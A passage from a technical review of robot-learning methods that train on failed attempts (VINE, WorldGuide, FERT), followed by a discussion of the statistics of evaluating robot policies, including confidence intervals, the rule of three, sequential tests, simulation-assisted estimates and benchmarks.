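| π0 with the reward as an input | Yes | 30.0% | 50.8% |
| VINE without failures | No | 50.0% | 66.3% |
| VINE | Yes | 61.1% | 75.2% |

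The last two rows differ in both the training data and the way plans were scored. Without failures, the planner ranked plans by its confidence in them, because a value function trained only on successes has no basis for rating any plan as likely to fail. The gain of 9 to 11 points therefore combines the effects of the failure data and the new scoring rule. On SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, VINE scored barely higher than π0 (40.6% against 38.9%).

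The second row shows the risk of training one network on both successes and failures with only a label to separate them. Zheng and colleagues found something similar when they trained a single generator on both, with "success:" or "failure:" in front of the instruction. It averaged 66.0%, compared with 70.0% when they didn't use raw failures. RECAP also trains one network on both kinds of attempt, but each of its tags reflects about a second of motion instead of the whole attempt, which may be why it does better.

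In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of a boundary between success and failure to the motions themselves. They trained a world model, a network that predicts features of upcoming camera images from the current image and the planned actions. A world model trained only on successes may predict that a cup will be lifted even if the gripper closes beside it, so they also trained theirs on failed attempts.

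A vision-language model then watched each failed attempt and marked when the failure began, to a tenth of a second. The team paired stretches of successful attempts with the most similar-looking failed stretches near that moment in the same task. For each pair, training penalised the world model by

$$\max\big(0,\; m - d(z^+, z^-)\big)$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the predicted futures of the successful and failed stretches, $d$ is a weighted distance and $m = 0.7$. The penalty disappears once the two futures are at least $m$ apart. Finally, the policy learned by imitation, with an extra penalty when the world model predicted that its actions would lead away from a successful outcome. The robot doesn't need the world model once training ends.

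This study has the most direct test of whether the choice of moment matters. The table shows success on 12 simulated two-armed tasks with randomised scenes.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 80.2% |
| World model trained on successes | 81.9% |
| World model trained on successes and failures | 83.5% |
| Plus random pairs from the same task | 77.1% |
| Plus pairs near the start of the failure | 84.2% |
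| Plus the most similar pairs near the start of the failure | 86.1% |

With random pairs, the policy performed worse than it did without the failures. The world model could tell the two examples in such a pair apart by irrelevant details, such as where the objects stood or how far the task had progressed. Choosing failures from about the right moment in the task reversed this drop, and choosing the most similar ones improved performance slightly more.

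The evidence from a physical arm is weak. The new policy succeeded in 11 of 60 trials and π0.5 in 7 of 60, a gap that would often arise by chance. All the policies tended to repeat a motion that had just failed.

### Practising the right successes

FERT (failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning), the method in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, uses each failure to select parts of successful attempts that the policy should practise more. It never trains on failed actions, either as examples or counterexamples.

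A group of robots runs the same policy, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Successful attempts go into a shared store. From each failed attempt, the software takes up to three seconds of observations, ending a third of a second before the recording stops because the last moments may show what happened after the task had failed.

The software turns each moment into a list of numbers $z$, using a frozen copy of the policy's own vision network and the robot's joint positions. It then looks in every stored success for the stretch that best matches the failed one:

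$$c = \min_{p}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big\| z^{\text{fail}}_i - z^{\text{succ}}_{p_i} \big\|$$

$M$ is the number of moments in the failed stretch, and $p_i$ is the moment in the successful attempt that matches moment $i$. The matches must stay in order, but the successful attempt may take up to twice as long over the same movement. The software keeps the ten successes with the lowest $c$ and extends each matching stretch by one second at each end.

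Every action chunk in the store has a priority $w$, which starts at 0.5. After each search, the priorities change to

$$w \leftarrow 0.88\,w + (\text{share of the chunk inside a retrieved stretch})$$

The policy keeps training by ordinary imitation on the stored successes, drawing each chunk with a probability proportional to its priority. After one search, a new chunk that lies entirely inside a retrieved stretch has a priority of $0.88 \times 0.5 + 1 = 1.44$, and a new chunk outside it has 0.44, so training will draw the chunk inside more than three times as often. If no later failure matches that chunk, its priority halves within about six searches.

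If a robot fails to get a charger plug into a socket, FERT finds ten occasions when a robot in much the same position got the plug in, possibly a different robot each time, and trains the policy on those. This shows what would have worked, provided that some robot has succeeded from a similar position, but it doesn't identify which movement was wrong.

FERT's method for finding when an attempt went wrong is cruder, because it always uses the end of the attempt. If the robot lays a manual down crookedly early on, this might stop the lid from closing two minutes later. FERT would then give the policy more practice at closing lids rather than at placing the manual.

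The paper also proves that this kind of practice helps in an idealised task with independent stages. If stage $k$ fails with probability $\phi_k$, the whole task succeeds with probability $J = \prod_k (1-\phi_k)$, and the benefit of one small training step on a successful example of stage $k$ is proportional to $\phi_k^2$. Practising a stage that fails 20% of the time therefore helps 16 times as much as practising one that fails 5% of the time. The proof assumes that the search gives more weight to stages that fail more often, so experiments are needed to check that it does.

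### Five tasks and up to 96 robots

The researchers tested FERT on five table-top tasks with two-armed AgiBot G2 robots. They ran 120 trials of each policy, split between two robots that had supplied no training data. RECAP started from the same policies as FERT.

| Task | Robots used for FERT | Starting policy | RECAP | FERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting flowers in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
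| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% |
| Average | | 81.0% | 85.8% | 97.3% |

These results are impressive for physical robots. Packaging a phone takes two to three minutes and ten steps in a fixed order, including passing the charger from one gripper to the other in mid-air. At a 98.3% success rate, a robot working nonstop would fail about once every 60 boxes, or every two to three hours.

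Six people who steered the robots remotely averaged an 80.7% success rate on the same tasks. FERT's policies beat that average on every task, but the people's results varied a lot. On phone packaging, one person succeeded in 5 of 20 trials and two each succeeded in 19.

Much of the progress came before FERT. After training on demonstrations alone, the policies averaged 36.3% success, and only 1.7% on phone packaging. Human-gated DAgger raised the average to 81.0%. For phone packaging, this stage used 978 attempts, and people were in control for 58% of the recorded time. FERT could hardly have started from 1.7%, because there would have been almost no successes to retrieve. So although FERT needed no further demonstrations or corrections, it depended on the earlier human work.

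### Failures, data or more robots

The main test of the failure-guided step used 16 robots on phone packaging. The success rate was 86.7% with the step and 64.2% when training instead drew uniformly from the stored successes. With 120 trials each, the 22.5-point gap is too large to be explained by chance in the trials.

However, practising its own successes made the policy worse, taking it from 79.2% to 64.2%. The failure-guided step more than reversed this drop, for a net gain of 7.5 points over the starting policy, which might be chance. The earlier proof predicts that even uniform practice should help, so its conditions evidently didn't hold here. It assumes tiny updates on successes from the current policy, whereas the real training took many steps on a store that included older attempts.

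Other settings mattered almost as much. Success fell to 57.5% without the extra second on either side of each retrieved stretch, to 70.8% when the factor was 0.8 instead of 0.88, and to 75.0% when the robots received new versions of the policy five times as often. Either FERT needs careful tuning or training runs vary a lot by chance. The results include only one trained policy per setting, so they don't show which, and some of the 22.5-point gap may also be variation between runs.

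The number of robots made a large difference too. These are the results for phone packaging:

| Robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it started. With eight robots, success at stool assembly also fell, from 81.7% to 75.0%. On all five tasks, training with the smallest group tested made the policy worse, though only slightly for the flowers and the T-shirt. The researchers suggest that a small group doesn't collect enough varied successes to match its failures. FERT also leaves the earlier demonstrations and corrections out of its store, so with a small group, the policy trains on a narrow set of recordings.

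Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots supplied far more attempts than 16, as well as more variety. Running 16 robots for six times as long would show which mattered, which would be useful to a company that has only 16 robots but can run them for longer. The researchers also didn't repeat the test without the failure-guided step on 96 robots, where a much larger store of successes might have made that step less important.

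The comparison with RECAP is the least convincing part of the study. The researchers used their own version of RECAP, which ran one round of practice instead of several and started from a policy that had never trained with tags. For phone packaging, RECAP had 458 new attempts and the 978 earlier ones, while the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts for FERT. At the same rate, four robots would have made about 410. FERT with four robots reached 50.8%, compared with RECAP's 75.0%. This comparison isn't fair either, because RECAP also had human corrections, but it suggests that FERT's lead came from having much more data rather than from learning more from each attempt.

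During the 96-robot run, operators still had to label every attempt, reset every scene and watch for danger. The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute, each of which needed a label and a reset. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any time outside the lunch break, and resets probably account for most of the idle time. FERT replaces skilled remote operators with people who can tidy a table and judge whether a box is properly closed. This work is easier to staff, but the amount of it still grows with the fleet.

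All the robots were the same model, and each policy did one task. Robots of the same model can still differ. In the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most attempts and two others failed in most of theirs. The final policy succeeded in 59 of 60 trials on each of the two test robots, but two is a small sample if robots differ that much.

### When the robots themselves break down

A success rate covers only attempts the robot was able to make. The 96-robot run lasted just under seven hours, excluding a lunch break, and in that time 22 of the robots had 30 faults between them. Nineteen were computer or network faults, such as a machine running out of memory. Nine were hardware faults in the wheeled base, joints, battery or sensors, and in the other two the robot wasn't ready, for instance because it was switched off. Computer and network faults typically lasted 15 minutes. Hardware faults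 typically lasted 8 minutes, but one lasted 72.

On average, a robot or group of robots dropped out every 22 minutes, but the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to faults. The training system restarted each failed robot's software while the others kept working. Based on the recorded run, stopping every robot for five minutes after each fault would have lost 14% of the attempts.

Faults can also share a cause. Four neighbouring robots stopped within two minutes of each other when memory ran out, and none recovered before the run ended. The policy ran in a data centre, and its actions reached the robots over a single link, so a failure there could have stopped all 96.

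The recorded rate is about one fault per robot in 22 hours of work. At 98.3% success and about four minutes per attempt, including the reset, the policy fails roughly once in four hours, so robots still need help more often because of policy failures than because of faults. If the policy reached 99.9%, it would fail about once in 68 hours, and faults would be about three times as common as policy failures. In a shop with a single robot, work would stop while the robot restarted.

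## What the number and kind of trials can show

FERT's 98.3% success rate at phone packaging came from 118 successes in 120 trials. Another 120 trials of the same policy would probably give a slightly different rate, since the parts never lie in quite the same place and the policy generates its actions from random noise. The strength of such evidence depends on the number of trials and on what they had in common.

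### The range around a success rate

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. For $s$ successes in $n$ trials, with $\hat p = s/n$, the Wilson interval, which Abuelsamen recommends for a fixed number of trials, has the endpoints

$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

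with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. If many teams computed such intervals, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, breaks down near 0 and 1. After three successes in three trials it gives an interval of zero width, as if the policy could never fail.

Nine successes in ten trials give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 60% to 98%, which means the robot could fail as often as two times in five or as rarely as once in fifty. For 118 successes in 120 trials, the interval is about 94% to 99.5%. At four minutes per attempt, including the reset, that ranges from a failure every 70 minutes to one every 14 hours. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that measuring a success rate of about 90% to within two percentage points takes 1,030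 runs.

When a policy never fails in testing, the useful number is the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out. A policy with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. After 20 such trials, the exact upper limit is still almost 14%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 200 hours for one robot at four minutes per trial. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700.

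### Trials with something in common

These formulas assume that trials are independent, meaning that once you know the true success rate, the result of one trial doesn't help you predict the next. Ten trials in which the same person puts the same mug on the same table don't meet this assumption. If that mug suits the gripper, it does so in all ten trials, so ten successes are good evidence about that mug but weak evidence about mugs in general.

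There is a rough correction for trials that come in groups of $m$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two trials in the same group, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent trials that would provide the same information. FERT's 120 trials were split evenly between two robots. If robots differ enough to make $\rho = 0.05$, those trials provide as much information about the average robot as 30 independent ones.

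The number of different objects tested also limits how precise a result can be. Abuelsamen calculates that 100 trials, five on each of 20 new objects, give an interval of about 20 points either way for new objects in general. Narrowing that to 10 points takes about 93 objects. Of the 40 papers on robot hands that report how many unseen objects they tested, half used ten or fewer. In their survey of physical AI, Gao and colleagues recommend computing intervals by resampling whole tasks, runs or sites, which keeps trials with a shared cause together.

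An interval applies only to the conditions tested. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot from Fauna Robotics that walked well on almost every surface but tripped on an unusually high-friction carpet. Some of Agility Robotics' older machines occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time. More trials on a new robot wouldn't have revealed that fault.

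### Comparing two policies

If two policies are tried ten times each and one succeeds nine times, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if the other succeeds three times or fewer. Gao and colleagues calculate that it takes about 356 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 70% of the time.

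Pairing trials can reduce the number needed to compare two policies. The tester runs both policies from the same starting position, for instance by laying a photograph of the first set-up over the live camera image and moving the objects until they match. Only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails help to show which is better. Suppose the policies succeed 50% and 70% of the time and disagree on 30% of starting positions. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs are then enough. The policies would disagree on about 17 of those pairs, and the better policy would succeed on 14 of the 17. Without pairing, the comparison would take 186 runs instead of 114.

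The order of the runs matters because conditions drift. Motors warm up, daylight fades and gripper pads wear down, so a policy that always runs in the morning may have an unfair advantage. Shuffling the order turns this bias into noise. The person who resets the scene and scores the result also shouldn't know which policy is running. Someone who hopes the new policy will win may put the cup down a little more carefully, or count an almost closed lid as a success. Writing the success criterion before the first trial reduces bias in the scoring.

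A team at the Toyota Research Institute followed rules like these and ran each policy 50 times on hardware for each task. Abuelsamen quotes the team as warning of a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

Even hundreds of trials of one trained network measure only that network. Showing that a new training method is better than an old one takes several training runs with each, because the random seed alone can change how a policy behaves. If a team trains three policies with each method and the methods are equally good, all three policies from the new method will still beat all three from the old one by chance one time in 20.

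A table that compares twelve methods on seven measures has 84 confidence intervals. At the 95% level, about four of them will miss the true value by chance, so teams that make many comparisons have to use a stricter threshold for each one.

### Stopping early

Testers comparing two policies often want to stop once one is clearly ahead. If they run an ordinary test at the 5% significance level after every trial and stop at the first significant result, the false positive rate rises far above 5%, because each check is another chance for a random difference to look significant. Sequential tests account for this repeated checking.

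Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, built one that works like a bet. A gambler starts with $X_0 = 1$ and, before each pair of runs, stakes a fraction $\xi$ on the new policy. If the two policies earn scores $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ between 0 and 1, the gambler's money becomes

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\big(1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big)$$

If the new policy is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test therefore ends when $X$ reaches 20, with the conclusion that the new policy is better. With $\xi = 0.5$ and scores of only 0 or 1, reaching 20 takes eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds. If the old policy wins one pair, the new one needs ten wins. The actual test adjusts $\xi$ as results come in.

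The scores can also give partial credit, such as 5/6 for completing five of six sub-tasks. Snyder and colleagues applied several tests to the Toyota team's records of 500 runs on five physical tasks. STEP, a 2025 sequential test for success-or-failure results, would have needed 376 of those runs. With partial credit, the new test would have needed 286 and an older general method 260, so the extra saving on these tasks came from the partial credit.

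Partial credit can rank a policy that never finishes a task above one that sometimes does. A policy that always completes five of six steps scores 0.83 but never delivers a finished box, while one that finishes half its attempts and does nothing in the rest scores 0.5. Teams that stop testing early can't report an ordinary Wilson interval, and they still need independent trials.

### Adding simulated trials

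Simulated runs are cheap, and there is a sound way to combine them with real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran some trials both ways, with the same object in the same position, to measure the simulator's average error. With $n$ such pairs and $N$ further simulated runs, the simplest version of their estimate is

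$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

where $Y$ is a real score and $f$ a simulated one. If the policy averages 80% in simulation but the real robot scores ten points lower in the pairs, the estimate is 70%.

With enough simulated runs, the first term becomes very precise, so the remaining uncertainty comes from the second. The method helps only if $Y - f$ has a lower variance than $Y$. When real and simulated scores have the same variance and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of $Y$, so $\rho$ must be above 0.5.

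In the experiments, simulation saved more real trials when its results correlated more closely with real ones. The team tested two policies on a physical arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and drew 60 pairs of real and simulated results at a time for the analysis. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the correlation was 0.72, and simulation saved over 25% of the real trials. For a version of π0 trained on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When the team left out the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and simulation saved no real trials. π0 did better at the other three positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained.

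That makes it hard to prove that a very reliable policy is reliable. Such a policy rarely fails, and simulation helps only if the simulated runs fail on the same rare occasions. More simulated runs can't fix this, because they don't reduce the uncertainty from the pairs. Relying on simulation alone is even riskier. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and 47 of 50 on the real arm.

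### What papers and benchmarks report

Of the 113 papers on robot hands in Abuelsamen's review, 89 include tests on a physical robot, and 19 of those don't state the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the most common number is ten and the median is 15. Papers since 2025 state the number slightly more often, but the number of trials hasn't grown. Nearly all the papers state a success criterion, but no two state the same one, so their success rates would be hard to compare even with many trials.

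A shared benchmark at least applies the same criterion to every policy. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) ran each of five policies ten times on each of 120 simulated table-top tasks. All five had been trained on real-robot data, so none could have memorised the simulator. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of attempts. The researchers warn that the uncertainty interval for a single task's success rate can extend 30 percentage points either way, and they recommend at least 100 attempts for claims about one task.

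NVIDIA's leaderboard for RoboLab gives raw counts, so readers can compute confidence intervals. π0-FAST succeeded in 98 of 420 attempts on tasks involving counting, position and combinations of objects, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 28%. But the 420 attempts cover only 42 tasks, so this interval is too narrow for a claim about new tasks.

RoboLab ranked four policies in the same order as *RoboArena* (2025), a benchmark on real robots. A random ordering would match one time in 24. In RoboArena, evaluators at seven institutions choose their own scenes and tasks. They run two policies from the same starting conditions, without knowing which is which, and judge which did better. An algorithm combines these judgements into a ranking.

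RoboArena covers far more settings than one laboratory could, but its top-ranked policy may still fail most of the time, because a ranking doesn't show how often a policy succeeds. Abuelsamen also points out that RoboArena reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. Snyder and colleagues applied their sequential test to four of its policies and needed 1,419 runs to distinguish them all.

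Cost limits all such efforts. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* finds many robot benchmarks but few up-to-date leaderboards. Automation can help. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, which resets and scores trials by itself and completed about 850 attempts at drawer tasks in a day, with three human interventions. At that pace, 3,000 attempts would take less than four days, though they would all use much the same drawer.

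*Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a much larger public effort, RoboColosseum, planned with the model-sharing company Hugging Face. It is to offer more than 100 robots, 140 environments and 10,000 hours of testing, and the partners intend to publish every attempt, including failures. If each attempt took four minutes, 10,000 hours would allow 150,000 attempts, or about 1,070 per environment. Ten policies could then have roughly 100 attempts each in every environment, enough to measure a success rate to within ten percentage points but far too few to confirm a failure rate of 0.1%.

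With every attempt public, outsiders could recount the successes under their own criteria and see which failures recur. O'Shei expects the failures to be most valuable as training data. They may be more useful for testing, because failed attempts are hard to learn from without corrections. The records would be more useful for both purposes if they also included retries, aborted runs and human help.

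### Robots at work

Continuous operation tests for problems that separate trials leave out, such as leftover mess, hot motors and computer crashes. Its natural measure is the time between interventions. By a version of the rule of three, if a robot works for $T$ hours without help, its rate of interventions is below about $3/T$ per hour with 95% confidence. Showing that it needs help less than once per forty-hour week therefore takes 120 hours without an intervention.

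The espresso run with RECAP lasted 13 hours. By that standard, even a run of that length without help would show only that the robot needs help less than once every 4.3 hours on average. Companies also choose which runs to publish. A robot that needs help once every ten hours on average has a 27% chance of running for 13 hours without it, so a team that films three 13-hour runs has about a 60% chance of recording at least one in which the robot needs no help.

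An audience cannot always see when people are helping a robot. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a public event in October 2024, and according to Understanding AI, people were pretty clearly steering them remotely.

Reports on commercial work, like Figure's on its BMW robots, often focus on speed and volume. In May 2026, a reporter from Understanding AI watched a Galbot robot take boxes off the shelves of a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse at about 40 seconds per item, and Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot had to retrain the robot for every new product, so its success rate on existing products would be a poor guide to how it would handle new ones.

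Gao and colleagues recommend reporting failures, maintenance and human support as well as running time, and separating first-try successes from those that needed a retry or human help. The seven-hour run with 96 robots is a good model for part of this, because its record includes the faults and how long they lasted.

Deployments usually have no control group, which makes them weaker evidence than trials in one respect. If output rises after a software update, the cause may instead be that workers have learned to lay the boxes straighter.

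### A fair test of learning from failure

To find out whether its packing robot improves by learning from failed attempts, a company needs to compare the new policy with one that starts from the same network, trains for the same number of steps and uses the same recorded attempts without the failures. A comparison with the old policy alone isn't enough, because further training can help or hurt whatever the data. For a second comparison policy, people should spend the hours that went into labelling or correcting failures on recording ordinary demonstrations instead.

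Four training runs per method, with 50 trials of each resulting policy, make 200 trials per method. That is about enough to tell an 80% success rate from a 90% one, provided the runs don't differ much from each other. Three methods would take 600 trials, or 40 hours at four minutes each. FERT's main control used a similar number of trials per method, 120, but only one trained policy.

Some of the trials should test kinds of failure that none of the compared policies trained on. Another team should choose these failures, or a new search should find them. If a learned judge supplied the training signal, people or separate sensors should score these trials instead.

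The test also needs more than one or two robots that supplied no training data. Even if ten new robots all work, about a quarter of all robots of that model could still fail, by the exact form of the rule of three. Showing that the method works for robots in general would also require testing other robot models.

Finally, the company should retest the robot's old skills after every round of training, because a skill can disappear and come back, which a final average would hide. Even if a retest finds no significant drop, the robot may have lost some of its skill. If an old skill goes from 18 successes in 20 trials to 16, chance could easily explain the change, but so could a true loss of 30 percentage points.
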